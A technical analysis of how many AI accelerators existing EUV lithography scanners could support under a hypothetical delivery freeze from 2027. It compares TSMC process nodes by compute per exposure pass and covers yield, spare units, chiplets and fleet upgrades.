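Suppose an AI accelerator's area on N5 is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, the mix that TSMC uses for a standard chip. Patel and Ahmad report that such a chip becomes 1.3 times as dense on N3E. If the logic shrinks by WikiChip Fuse's factor of 1.56 and nothing else shrinks, the chip becomes only 1.22 times as dense. The table uses both figures. For N7, the range depends on how much of the SRAM and analog circuitry shrank between N7 and N5.

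| Process | Chips per wafer (N5 = 1) | Compute per wafer (N5 = 1) | Compute per pass (N5 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7, without EUV | 0.66–0.79 | 0.57–0.69 | No upper bound |
| N5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N4P | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| N3E | 1.22–1.30 | 1.37–1.46 | 0.86–1.07 |
| N2 | 1.40–1.50 | 1.77–1.88 | 0.85–1.32 |

N3E produces far more compute per wafer than N5, but its extra EUV passes offset nearly all of the gain. N4P produces slightly more compute per exposure than N3E, even at the top of N3E's range. N2 could beat both if it needs only 20 passes, and would be about level with N3E at 25.

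Counting passes probably overstates how much compute the newer nodes give per hour of scanner time, because finer features need a higher dose and so take longer to expose. If the average dose were 45 mJ/cm² for N5's layers and a third higher for N3E's, an NXE:3800E would process about 175 wafers per hour on N5 and 145 on N3E. N3E would then give 71% to 89% as much compute as N5 per hour of scanner time. If N2's average dose were another third higher, N2 would give 57% to 89% as much as N5. These doses are illustrative, and coarser layers probably need less. But any rise in average dose from one node to the next favours the older node, so the N5 family seems the best choice among the EUV processes for a chipmaker that is short only of scanner time.

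### On-chip memory and the break-even density

N3E's 19 passes are 36% more than N5's if N5 takes 14, and 58% more if N5 takes 12. With a 12% speed gain, N3E needs 21% more chips per wafer to match N5's compute per pass in the first case, and 41% more in the second. If the designer chooses lower power instead of higher speed, N3E needs the full 36% or 58% more chips per wafer. Even a chip made entirely of logic could not reach 58%.

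SRAM makes the break-even harder to reach because its cells stopped shrinking. The N3E cell is exactly the same size as the N5 cell, and the N3B cell is only 5% smaller, as WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* reported. The gain for a whole chip depends on how much of it is logic:

**Gain in chips per wafer = 1 ÷ (logic share ÷ logic density gain + 1 − logic share)**

| Share of the N5 chip that is logic | Gain in chips per wafer on N3E | Compute per pass if N5 takes 14 passes (N5 = 1) | Compute per pass if N5 takes 12 passes (N5 = 1) |
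|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.56 | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| 70% | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 1.22 | 1.01 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

N3E gives more AI compute per EUV exposure than N5 if logic covers more than 49% of the chip, assuming N5 takes 14 EUV passes. If N5 takes 12 passes, the threshold is 82%. Designers have been adding more SRAM to their chips to raise performance, which favors N5. But they could also put the SRAM on a separate chip made on an older node.

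The factor of 1.56 applies to the densest logic cells. For the larger, faster cells, the published dimensions imply a gain of about 34% from N5 to N3E. An accelerator on N3E that is half logic and uses those cells would get only 81% to 94% of N5's compute per pass. On N2 the memory cell shrinks again, by 17%, so SRAM does not limit the whole chip's density gain as it does on N3E.

### Passes behind a gigawatt

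Patel estimates about 2 million EUV passes per gigawatt, but itemises only the 1.1 million for its 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres. The pass counts above can be used to fill in the missing steps.

His 6,000 wafers at 5 nanometres, with 14 passes each, add 84,000 exposures. *ASML Investor Day takeaways* (van Gerven, 2024) gives ASML's figure of five EUV exposures per DRAM wafer in 2025, so 170,000 DRAM wafers add 850,000, bringing the total to 2.03 million. At his assumed scanner speed and uptime, that takes 3.4 scanners, close to his figure of 3.5.

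The arithmetic is therefore correct, but it starts from wafer counts for which Patel is the only source. Live in the Future assumes 39 good chips per wafer for a processor the size of Nvidia's H100. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would yield 2.1 million such chips, or one for every 470 watts of data centre power, which is low for so large a chip. The 55,000 wafers may also include central processors and networking chips, or allow for lower yield.

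Memory accounts for about 42% of the passes in this estimate, and its share could soon exceed half. According to van Gerven, ASML expects 7 to 10 EUV exposures per DRAM wafer in 2030, or fewer if memory makers adopt High-NA. With the same number of wafers, memory would then need 1.2 to 1.7 million passes per gigawatt, or 50% to 59% of the total, and the scanners needed per gigawatt would rise from 3.4 to between 4.0 and 4.9. Newer DRAM also stores more bits per wafer, but to keep passes per bit from rising, a wafer would have to hold 40% more bits with seven passes than with five, and twice as many with ten.

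High-bandwidth memory requires especially many EUV passes per bit. Patel estimates that ordinary DRAM stores about four times as many bits per wafer. Switching accelerators to ordinary DRAM could save up to three-quarters of the memory passes, but the processors would spend much of their time waiting for data. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, transfers about 2.5 terabytes per second. Ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of chip edge transfers 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, about 20 to 40 times less.

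A gigawatt is also a poor unit for comparing nodes, because a less efficient chip draws more power to do the same work. If all the power went to the processors, a gigawatt of N5 chips would take about 30% fewer processor passes than a gigawatt of N3E chips with the same design and speed, but it would also deliver 27% less compute.

The table avoids this problem by holding compute constant. It shows what each node would need to match the compute in one gigawatt of Rubin systems, counting 19 passes for each 3 nanometre wafer. The total in every row includes the same 934,000 passes for memory and 5 nanometre chips.

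| Node for the main processors | Processor wafers | EUV passes for the processors | Total EUV passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7, without EUV | 109,000–140,000 | 0 | 0.93 million |
| N5 | 75,000–80,000 | 0.90–1.12 million | 1.84–2.06 million |
| N4P | 69,000–73,000 | 0.82–1.03 million | 1.76–1.96 million |
| N3E | 55,000 | 1.05 million | 1.98 million |
| N2 | About 43,000 | 0.85–1.06 million | 1.78–2.00 million |

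Switching from N3E to another EUV node changes total AI compute by between −11% and +4%. The uncertainty in the pass counts is about as large as this effect, so a forecast under a freeze can treat these nodes as roughly equal.

### Seven nanometres without EUV

N7 uses no EUV passes, so its compute per pass is unlimited and it beats every other node on this measure, however few chips it yields. TSMC's next step, N6, is a version of N7 that uses EUV for some layers, and it shows how misleading the measure can be. A customer can move an N7 design to N6 without changing the size of the chip, and yield improves because the process needs fewer masks, according to TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*. The N6 wafer is at least as good in every practical respect, yet its compute per pass is finite.

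AI compute per EUV exposure has no upper bound, so a shortage of EUV scanners cannot by itself limit the number of AI processors. Chinese companies already make 7 nanometre chips with DUV scanners alone. Patel notes that Huawei now puts two chips instead of one in each Ascend accelerator package, which raises performance without a finer process.

Memory would limit the gain. If every 3 nanometre processor in Patel's gigawatt moved to N7, the memory and the 5 nanometre chips would still need 0.93 million EUV passes, so the same scanners could support about 2.1 times as much AI compute. A larger gain would require memory makers to use less EUV.

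Switching to N7 would make other resources run short sooner. Matching the output of one N3E wafer takes two to two and a half N7 wafers, and each N7 wafer goes through more lithography steps than an N5 wafer. A fab that switched would therefore need many more DUV scanners, etching machines and square metres of cleanroom. The processors would also use about 29% more electricity than on N3E for the same output, because each chip would be slower at the same power.

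The host of Patel's interview, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that 7 nanometre production might add 50 or 100 gigawatts. He guessed that the world makes about 150,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres and a similar number at 7. At that rate, a year's 7 nanometre production would be 1.8 million wafers. By the table above, these would match the compute of 13 to 17 gigawatts of Rubin systems while drawing about 17 to 21 gigawatts. That is a large addition but well short of his suggestion, and it would divert every 7 nanometre wafer from its present use.

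Dylan Patel thinks chipmakers might return to 7 nanometres if compute became scarce enough, though he considers a large-scale return unlikely, mainly because a model has to run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second within a chip, about one terabyte per second between nearby chips, and about a tenth of a terabyte per second between racks. Splitting the work among more, weaker chips sends more of the data over the slower links. New designs could bring some of Rubin's improvements to 7 nanometres, but he says not all of them. The wafer counts for N7 are therefore probably too low.

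### What chipmakers were building in 2026

Chipmakers are moving their newest accelerators to finer nodes, even though this may not increase compute per EUV exposure. In January, ASML said its AI customers were moving from 4 to 3 nanometres. On the July results call, Christophe Fouquet said chipmakers were expanding 3 nanometre capacity for the latest generation of accelerators, according to StatementDog's transcript. He said the investment at 5 and 4 nanometres supported the various other chips that AI products need.

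This makes sense as long as buyers care more about compute per watt and whole-system performance than about scanner time. By Patel's figures, the EUV scanners needed to make the chips for a gigawatt of data center capacity cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs about $50 billion. N5 processors would use about 12% more electricity than N3E processors for the same compute and save at most about 7% of the EUV passes, so customers have little reason to choose them.

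If EUV scanner deliveries stopped, older production lines would be more valuable than their age suggests. Patel and Ahmad put TSMC's N5 capacity at well over 120,000 wafers a month in 2022. At 120,000 a month, the lines would produce 1.44 million wafers a year, which could match the processors in 18 or 19 gigawatts of Rubin systems if they were all used for accelerators. Much of that capacity now goes to phones and other products, and their makers would have to give it up.

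## Yield, die size and chiplets

Higher yield produces more AI compute from the same number of exposure passes, and large AI chips lose the most to defects. Chipmakers already recover much of that loss by selling chips with faulty parts switched off, and they can save more passes by making only part of an accelerator on the newest process node.

### From defects to good chips

A die is one rectangle of silicon from the wafer. The simplest model of yield assumes that defects, including the printing failures that low resist doses can cause, fall at random, so the average number on a die is the defect density (D) times the die's area (A). The chance that a die has none is:

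**Yield = exp(−D × A)**

At 0.10 defects per cm², an 800 mm² (8 cm²) die has 0.8 defects on average, and 45% of dies have none. At 0.05 defects per cm², 67% have none, so the same wafer provides 49% more good chips. For a 100 mm² die, the same improvement raises yield only from 90% to 95%.

Real defects tend to cluster. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips built from several dies, therefore uses a different formula, in which a smaller c means more clustering:

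**Yield = (1 + D × A ÷ c)⁻ᶜ**

With c = 3 (an illustrative value), the 800 mm² die yields 49% at the higher defect density and 69% at the lower one. The relative gain in yield shrinks from 49% to 40% because many of the defects the fab removes were on dies that had other defects.

### Selling chips with faulty units

An AI processor contains many copies of the same calculating unit, so its designer can include spares and switch off any faulty units. Nvidia's H100 has 144 such units on an 814 mm² die, and the fastest version uses 132 of them. AMD's 2025 accelerator, the MI350X, uses 32 of the 36 units on each compute die.

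Suppose 640 mm² of an 800 mm² die consists of 64 identical units, and a defect there disables only the unit it hits. The other 160 mm² holds circuits without spares, where any defect ruins the chip.

| Faulty units allowed | Usable dies at 0.10 defects per cm² | Usable dies at 0.05 defects per cm² | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 67% | 49% |
| Up to 2 of 64 | 83% | 92% | 11% |
| Up to 4 of 64 | 85% | 92% | 8% |

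Selling every chip with 62 of its 64 units enabled reduces its computing power by 3% but nearly doubles the number of usable chips at the higher defect density. It also makes the potential gain from a cleaner process much smaller. Starting from 0.10 defects per cm², eliminating every defect and enabling all 64 units would raise compute per wafer by 24%, compared with 123% if the chips had no spare units.

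Unlike in this example, some defects in real designs disable more than one unit. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) simulates clustered defects to estimate effective yield when spare cores can replace faulty ones. A forecast that applies the simple yield formula to a whole AI die will overstate the gain still available.

### Yields at 5, 3 and 2 nanometres

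A yield percentage means little without a die size, as former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger pointed out in December 2024, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%*. By the simple formula, a 90% yield on a 100 mm² phone chip implies about 0.105 defects per cm². At that defect density, an 800 mm² die without spare circuits would yield 43%.

| Process | Date | Yield or defect density | Status |
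|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | November 2019 | 0.09 per cm² | TSMC figure, three quarters into volume production |
| N5 | Before volume production in 2020 | 80% on average | TSMC figure for a test chip |
| N5 | August 2020 | 0.10–0.11 per cm² | TSMC figure |
| N3, first version | Early production | 60–80% | Analysts' estimates |
| N3E | May 2024 | Equal to N5 at the same age | TSMC statement |
| N2 | December 2024 | Over 60% | Press report on trial production |
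| N2 | 2025, two quarters before volume production | Lower defect density than N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage | TSMC statement |
| N2 | 2026 | Near 90% | Leak |

The best figures are the defect densities for N7 and N5 that *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020) reports from TSMC's presentations. TSMC expected N5's defect density to fall below 0.10 in the following quarter. In *TSM Defect Density Trend and Projection for 5nm*, forum contributor hskuo read one of TSMC's charts as projecting about 0.06, which is plausible but a weak basis for a forecast.

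The N5 test chip yielded 80%, but a chip the size of a phone processor would have had a much lower yield, according to AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*. The N3 range comes from Tom's Hardware's *Analysts Estimate TSMC's 3nm Yields Between 60% and 80%*, which warns that the estimates may mix commercial wafers with test wafers. Xataka's *Apple encuentra en los 2 nm una salida a sus problemas* reports the N2 leak, again without a die size.

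TSMC's statements about N2 are more reliable but less exact, because the company published its defect density curve without values. The curve starts above N5's and then falls steeply, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. In 2026, TSMC said that N2's yield was improving faster than 3 nanometre yield had, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges*. Samsung probably has more room to improve. Its 2 nanometre yield was about 60% earlier in 2026, according to IT之家's *台积电产能吃紧，消息称三星欲凭 2nm 工艺抢夺谷歌亚马逊服务器芯片订单*.

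### New processes and mature ones

Defect density falls fastest around the start of volume production, as engineers find and fix the most common faults, and then levels off. Engineers learn faster when they make more wafers and a wider variety of chips, according to Tom's Hardware. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* reported that N7's defect density fell faster than that of any earlier TSMC node but levelled off at a similar value.

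For the example die with two spare units, reducing defects raises output much more when a process is new than when it is mature. Improving from 0.30 (an illustrative starting value) to 0.10 defects per cm² would increase the number of usable dies per wafer by 90%. Going from 0.10 to 0.05 would add 11%, and going from 0.05 to 0.04 would add less than 2%.

Most of the world's EUV output already comes from mature processes. By 2025, TSMC's first 3 nanometre process was in its fourth year of volume production and N3E was in its third, according to the company's annual report. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 2 nanometre chips brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, 3 nanometre chips 33% and 5 nanometre chips 28%. Weighted by revenue, a 25% rise in 2 nanometre yield would increase the three generations' combined output of working chips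 by only about 3%.

N2's share is growing quickly, but the process entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, so it would be past its first year if a freeze started in 2027. Jacobs notes in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* that TSMC began N2 with both phone chips and AI chips, whereas it usually starts with small phone chips. Large dies may therefore have benefited from yield learning sooner than on earlier nodes.

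Later nodes would start new yield learning curves, but these wouldn't add much lasting growth. TSMC plans to start production on its A14 process in 2028 and on A13 in 2029. Each will at first waste more EUV passes on faulty chips than the mature process it replaces, and much of the later improvement will only recover that loss. A chipmaker short of scanners could avoid the loss by staying on an older node longer.

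For mature processes, a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 defects per cm² over five years would add about 2% a year to the output of the example die. If the fabs are already at 0.06 and reach 0.04, the gain would be under 1% a year. The smaller gain seems more likely for TSMC's 5 and 3 nanometre lines, because N5 was already close to 0.10 in its first year.

### Splitting an accelerator into chiplets

A designer can also split a large chip into several smaller dies, or chiplets, and connect them in one package. This chiplet disaggregation lets the compute logic stay on the newest node while the parts that gain less from it (input and output circuits, other analogue circuits and some of the SRAM) move to a process with few or no EUV passes.

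Suppose the 800 mm² accelerator is made on N3E, with 19 EUV passes per wafer. Its area is again 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue. The designer moves all 160 mm² of analogue circuits and 80 mm² of SRAM to a support die, then adds 40 mm² of links to the compute die. The compute die shrinks to 600 mm². The support die takes up about 300 mm² because it also needs links and its SRAM is larger on an older node.

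A common approximation gives the number of whole dies on a 300 millimetre wafer, with A in square millimetres:

**Dies per wafer ≈ π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A)**

The table assumes that both designs have 64 units, tolerate two faulty ones and are made at 0.10 defects per cm².

| | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Area on N3E | 800 mm² | 600 mm² |
| N3E dies per wafer | 64 | 90 |
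| Usable share | 83% | 94% |
| Usable N3E dies per wafer | 53 | 85 |
| EUV passes per accelerator, support die on N7 without EUV | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| EUV passes per accelerator, support die on N6 with four EUV passes | 0.36 | 0.25 |

With the support die on N7, the same number of passes makes 60% more accelerators. The smaller compute die accounts for a little over half of that gain. The rest comes from less waste at the wafer's edge and from higher yield, because most of the circuits without spares have moved to the support die. If the support die is on N6 instead, the gain is 43%.

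### What the split costs

Sending data between dies takes more energy than sending it across one die. The two halves of Nvidia's B200 can exchange 10 terabytes (80 trillion bits) per second. If each bit takes half a picojoule (an illustrative figure), the links draw 40 watts, or 4% of the power of a 1,000-watt accelerator. Communication also takes time, so *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) weighs latency against yield when choosing the number and placement of dies.

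A fab can test each chiplet and discard the bad ones before assembly, but one failed connection in the package may still waste every good die in it, along with the EUV passes used to make them. For a single-die chip, *Chiplet Actuary* multiplies the yields of the wafer, die, packaging and testing steps, but it says this is too simple for chips with several dies because their manufacturing flow is more complex.

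TSMC (2026) plans a package for 2028 with about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. As an illustration, if attaching each of these 30 parts succeeds 99.9% of the time and no repair is possible, 97% of packages work. If the success rate is 99.5%, 86% work. Chipmakers therefore need very reliable assembly to keep adding dies.

If splitting the example accelerator causes an extra 3% packaging loss and the links reduce its computing power by 5%, the gain in compute per pass falls from 60% to 47% with a support die on N7, and from 43% to 32% with one on N6. Smaller chips gain less from splitting. *Monad* (2023) compared the cost of two AI accelerator designs with that of single dies three times as large. Splitting saved more for the larger design, Google's TPU, than for the smaller Gemmini, where die costs barely fell and bonding added expense.

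Packaging capacity could also limit the gain. TSMC's CoWoS process mounts processors and memory side by side on an interposer, a layer of fine wiring. TSMC measures these packages in reticles, where one reticle is a full scanner field of 858 mm². It now makes 5.5-reticle packages and plans a 14-reticle package for 2028. Each of those would cover about 12,000 mm², so fewer than six would fit on a 300 mm wafer.

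An EUV freeze would not directly stop chipmakers from adding packaging lines, because interposer wiring is coarse enough for older lithography. TSMC expects its packaging capacity to grow significantly through 2027, according to *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026). TSMC also now takes 30% less time to bring new versions of its CoWoS packaging from development to high-volume production. Demand is growing quickly too, and the company expects to ship eleven times as many AI accelerator wafers in 2026 as in 2022.

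### How much is left to move

Recent accelerators divide their circuits in very different ways.

| Accelerator | Compute dies | Support dies |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X, late 2023 | Eight on N5, about 115 mm² each | Four on N6, about 370 mm² each |
| Nvidia B200, 2024 | Two on a version of N5, each near the 858 mm² limit | None |
| AMD MI350X, 2025 | Eight on N3P | Two on N6 |
| Nvidia Rubin, 2026 | Two at 3 nanometres, each near the limit | Separate input-output dies |
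| AMD MI455X, 2026 | 2 nanometres | 3 nanometres |

The MI300X has little circuitry left to move off N5, since about 62% of its processor silicon is already in the N6 support dies. If N5 takes 14 EUV passes and N6 takes four, the whole set of dies needs 44% fewer passes than the same area on N5 would. The true saving is smaller, because the support circuits would take up less space on N5. The support dies are so large that they still account for nearly a third of the EUV exposure.

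Nvidia split the B200 mainly because one die could not be any larger. Both halves still carry their own input and output circuits on an EUV-heavy process, so much more of this design could move to a process that uses less EUV. Nvidia has already moved some of these circuits in Rubin.

AMD's newest design loses most of the EUV saving. If the MI455X's support dies take 19 EUV passes per wafer and its compute dies take 20 to 25, the support dies need only 5 to 24% fewer passes than the same area of compute die. Support dies made on a finer process can hold more circuits and use less power, but a freeze on EUV scanner deliveries would strengthen the case for returning to N6 or N7.

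These circuits can also go in memory packages. Nvidia is developing a version of high-bandwidth memory that moves the memory controller from the processor to the base die, the logic die under each memory stack. This could free 25% more area on the processor, according to unconfirmed claims in DonanımHaber's *AMD'den Samsung'a büyük sipariş*. But Samsung plans to make future base dies for Nvidia and AMD with a 2-nanometre process. If those dies replace ones made with few EUV passes, the total number of EUV passes per accelerator could increase.

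Because some leading designs have already moved these circuits, the average remaining gain is well below the 32 to 47% in the worked example. If further splitting raised compute per pass by 10 to 25% across all the main processors, total AI compute from the same scanners would rise by 5 to 12%, since memory uses nearly half of the passes. Over five years, that is about 1 to 2% a year. Nearly all of this gain would depend on designers choosing older processes for their support dies, the opposite of AMD's latest choice.

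## How fast capacity could grow with no new deliveries

If deliveries of EUV scanners stopped at the start of 2027 but upgrades continued, the world's existing scanners could plausibly support about 42% more annual production of AI compute by the end of 2031, even with unchanged chip designs. That is growth of 7.3% a year. Most of it would come from changes that chipmakers can make only once, so growth would slow to about 1% a year from 2032 to 2036 unless ASML fitted much stronger light sources to old machines.

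These estimates combine the factors in three equations:

**Exposure passes = scanners × productive hours ÷ (overhead + exposure time)**

**Wafers = exposure passes ÷ passes per wafer**

**AI compute = wafers × compute per wafer**

Productive hours are availability times utilization, and exposure time depends on dose and source power.

### The fleet at the start of 2027

The model starts with 375 Low-NA scanners, about 310 at the end of 2025 plus 65 from 2026. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* seems to include High-NA machines in its 44 EUV shipments for 2024, so the true number of Low-NA scanners may be slightly lower. The fleet's output is indexed at 100, so the mix of scanner models matters more than the total number of scanners.

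ASML does not publish that mix. According to Equibles' transcript of ASML's January call, most of the Low-NA scanners sold in 2025 were 3800s. On the July call, Roger Dassen said that the first half of 2026 still included quite a few 3600Ds. The split below is an estimate based on those remarks, and it assumes that owners have fitted some but not all of the available upgrades. ASML was still rolling out the 3800E upgrade to 220 wafers per hour in early 2026 (ASML, 2026).

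| Model | Scanners | Average rated wafers per hour | Overhead per wafer | Exposure per wafer at 30 mJ/cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B and 3400C | 85 | 145 | 10.5 s | 14.3 s |
| NXE:3600D | 180 | 170 | 10.5 s | 10.7 s |
| NXE:3800E | 110 | 225 | 8.0 s | 8.0 s |
| Whole fleet | 375 | 180 | About 10 s | About 10 s |

The fleet's average source power works out to roughly 400 W. Assuming an average production dose of 45 mJ/cm², exposure takes 15 seconds and the whole pass takes 25 seconds.

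The index treats every scanner delivered by the end of 2026 as fully running, so it overstates actual output in 2026. The 65 machines delivered that year make up about 20% of the fleet's rated throughput, but many will have spent much of the year waiting to be installed or being tested. If they did a quarter of a full year's work, the fleet's 2026 output was only about 85 on this scale. Output under a freeze would then show a further one-time rise of about 18% over actual 2026 output, mostly in 2027.

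### Values for each factor

| Factor | Start | Low | Central | High | In place by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners lost each year | – | 1% | 0.5% | 0% | Every year |
| Productive hours, as a share of the year | 73.6% | 73.6% | 79.0% | 85.5% | 2029 |
| Average dose (mJ/cm²) | 45 | 45 | 40 | 34 | 2030 |
| Source power after ordinary upgrades | 400 W | 450 W | 500 W | 600 W | 2031 |
| The same after ten years | 400 W | 500 W | 600 W | 600 W | 2036 |
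| Overhead per wafer | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s | 9 s, later 8 s | 2031 and 2036 |
| Share of scanners with a 1,000 W source | 0% | 0%, later 33% | 10%, later 67% | 30%, later 100% | 2031 and 2036 |
| Passes per wafer, for a 20-pass process | 20 | 20 | 18.5 | 16.5 | 2031 |
| Compute per wafer | 100 | 100 | 104 | 110 | 2031 |

The low value for source power is roughly what the fleet would reach if every owner installed the fastest upgrade known today. Reaching the central value would also require some of the new upgrade packages that ASML plans for 2027 and 2028. The estimate of productive hours starts from 92% availability and 80% utilization, which rise to 94% and 84% in the central case.

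The central dose estimate assumes that better resists reduce the dose by 20% and that other changes, such as replacing two coarse exposures with one fine one, reverse about half of that reduction. The same proportional cut in passes applies to DRAM wafers.

Several small changes affect compute per wafer. In the central case, better yield adds 2% and moving circuits onto support chiplets adds 5%, while looser spacing reduces compute by 2% and defects from lower doses reduce it by 1%. In the high case, yield adds 5% and chiplets add 12%, while spacing reduces compute by 4% and defects reduce it by 2.5%. The choice of process node adds nothing, because the EUV nodes give similar compute per pass.

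In its April interview, ASML said that a Low-NA scanner with a 1,000 W source will not reach 330 wafers per hour until 2031. It has not confirmed a retrofit for installed machines.

### Why the gains do not simply multiply

A stronger source and a more sensitive resist both shorten the 15 seconds of exposure but not the 10 seconds of overhead. Raising source power from 400 W to 1,000 W would increase the average scanner's throughput by 56%, and cutting the dose from 45 to 34 mJ/cm² would increase it by 17%. Making both changes would increase it by 72%, less than the 83% obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because the overhead stays the same. Even if exposure took no time, throughput would rise only to 2.5 times its starting level.

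The order also affects which change is worth making. On a 400 W scanner, lowering the dose increases the output of working chips unless it ruins at least 15% of all chips. On a 1,000 W scanner, it raises throughput by only 10%, so ruining 9% of the chips cancels the gain. Fabs with high-power sources might therefore keep the dose high, or even raise it, and use some of the extra power to improve yield.

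Productive hours have a firm ceiling. From 73.6%, a perfect scanner in a perfect fab could gain 36% and then nothing more.

### Results under three rules

The first rule stops both deliveries and upgrades, though owners can still repair their scanners, change resists and redesign masks. The second stops only deliveries. The third is the same as the second but adds the assumption that ASML can retrofit 1,000 W sources. The table gives central estimates for unchanged chip designs, with yearly growth in brackets.

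| Rule | Period | Exposure passes | Wafers | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries and upgrades frozen | 5 years | +12% (2.3%) | +21% (3.9%) | +26% (4.7%) |
| | 10 years | +9% (0.9%) | +18% (1.7%) | +23% (2.1%) |
| Upgrades allowed | 5 years | +27% (4.8%) | +37% (6.5%) | +42% (7.3%) |
| | 10 years | +35% (3.0%) | +46% (3.9%) | +52% (4.3%) |
| Upgrades and 1,000 W sources | 5 years | +31% (5.5%) | +42% (7.2%) | +47% (8.0%) |
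| | 10 years | +56% (4.5%) | +69% (5.4%) | +75% (5.8%) |

The 42% figure works out as follows. At 40 mJ/cm² and 500 W, exposure takes 10.7 seconds instead of 15, so a pass takes 20.7 seconds instead of 25 and throughput rises by 21%. More productive hours add 7%, and losing 0.5% of scanners a year takes away 2.5%, which leaves 27% more passes. Cutting passes per wafer from 20 to 18.5 raises the gain to 37% more wafers, and 4% more compute per wafer brings the total increase in compute to 42%.

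Freezing upgrades as well as deliveries would cut the five-year capacity gain from 42% to 26%. Capacity would still grow because resists, working hours and wafer processes can all improve without help from ASML.

The next table shows the extremes, with every factor at its low value or every factor at its high value.

| Rule | Period | Exposure passes | Wafers | AI compute | AI compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
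| Deliveries and upgrades frozen | 5 years | −5% to +36% | −5% to +65% | −5% to +82% | −1.0% to 12.7% |
| | 10 years | −10% to +36% | −10% to +65% | −10% to +82% | −1.0% to 6.1% |
| Upgrades allowed | 5 years | +2% to +75% | +2% to +113% | +2% to +134% | 0.4% to 18.5% |
| | 10 years | +3% to +87% | +3% to +126% | +3% to +149% | 0.3% to 9.5% |
| Upgrades and 1,000 W sources | 5 years | +2% to +87% | +2% to +127% | +2% to +150% | 0.4% to 20.1% |
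| | 10 years | +16% to +132% | +16% to +181% | +16% to +209% | 1.5% to 11.9% |

The factors are unlikely to all land at the same end of their ranges. If they vary independently and their effects combine as the square root of the sum of squares, the five-year gain with upgrades allowed is about 23% to 76%, or 4% to 12% a year. Source power combined with overhead, and passes per wafer, contribute the most to that spread, while scanner losses contribute the least.

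These figures all hold AI's share of exposure passes constant. If that share rose from 30% to 45%, AI compute in every row would be 1.5 times as high.

### Gains that happen once and gains that recur

If scanner deliveries stop but upgrades are still allowed, AI compute grows by 7.3% a year in the first five years and by 1.3% a year in the next five. If upgrades stop too, it shrinks by 0.5% a year in the second five years, because only scanner losses continue. Retrofitting scanners with 1,000 W light sources keeps growth at 3.6% a year until the retrofits are finished.

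Growth slows partly because the model assumes that chipmakers improve hours, doses, passes and compute per wafer by 2031 and make no further gains afterward. Engineers would no doubt find more improvements after that, but nobody can yet say what they would be.

Chip design is the main factor that could keep growing, but the model does not include it. According to Dylan Patel's figures, computing speed per die rose eightfold between Nvidia's A100 in 2020 and Rubin in 2026. The move from 7 to 3 nanometres accounts for a factor of 2.0 to 2.6. Everything else accounts for the remaining factor of 3.1 to 4.0, which is equivalent to growth of 21% to 26% a year.

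Some of that growth came from running each die at much higher power, which becomes harder to repeat as chips get hotter. Faster processors also need more memory bandwidth, and making memory takes EUV passes too. But a freeze on scanners would not affect design improvements, and if these added even 10% a year, AI compute with upgrades allowed would grow by about 18% a year and reach 2.3 times its starting level after five years.

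### Growth without a freeze

On the July call transcribed by StatementDog, Dassen said that shipping 30% more Low-NA scanners in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity because the mix is shifting to faster models. This implies that the average scanner shipped in 2027 will be about 11.5% faster than the average one in 2026, which is consistent with the speeds of the individual models. If ten of the 85 machines in 2027 are 3800Fs and the rest are 3800Es at 230 wafers per hour, the average is 234. The 2026 average would then be about 209, which matches a mix in which roughly 18 of that year's 65 scanners were 3600Ds.

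The 45% is the increase in shipments over the previous year, not the growth in the world's EUV capacity. Adding 85 scanners that average 234 wafers per hour would raise the whole fleet's rated throughput by about 29% in 2027. The 2026 shipments raised it by about a quarter.

Suppose ASML ships 85 scanners in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028 to 2031, with all of the later ones being 3800Fs. The fleet's rated throughput would then triple in five years, or grow by 24% a year. With the central improvements in upgrades, doses, hours, passes and chips, AI compute would reach about four times its starting level, compared with 1.4 times under a freeze that allowed upgrades. The freeze would therefore make AI chip output in 2031 nearly two-thirds lower than it could otherwise be.

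That comparison may understate the loss, since demand already exceeds ASML's planned output. *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (LaPedus, 2026) quotes an analyst estimate that TSMC might get 38 of 88 EUV scanners in 2027 but wants about 45. The comparison could also overstate the loss, because ASML has only said that it is studying the increase to 110, and shipments could fall if demand for AI chips weakened.

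### What else could run short

Testing and packaging would have to keep pace with the extra exposure passes (Market Business News, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

In the central case with upgrades, wafer output grows by 6.5% a year. The industry is preparing for much faster growth. ASML plans to raise its capacity for immersion DUV scanners by 30% in 2027 and may do so again in 2028, and DRAM makers plan several very large new fabs that will open in phases. If those investments went ahead, a freeze on EUV scanner deliveries would leave the industry with more cleanroom space and other equipment than it had EUV scanners to match. Companies might therefore cancel some of the investments, but they would probably still keep enough for growth of 6 or 7% a year.

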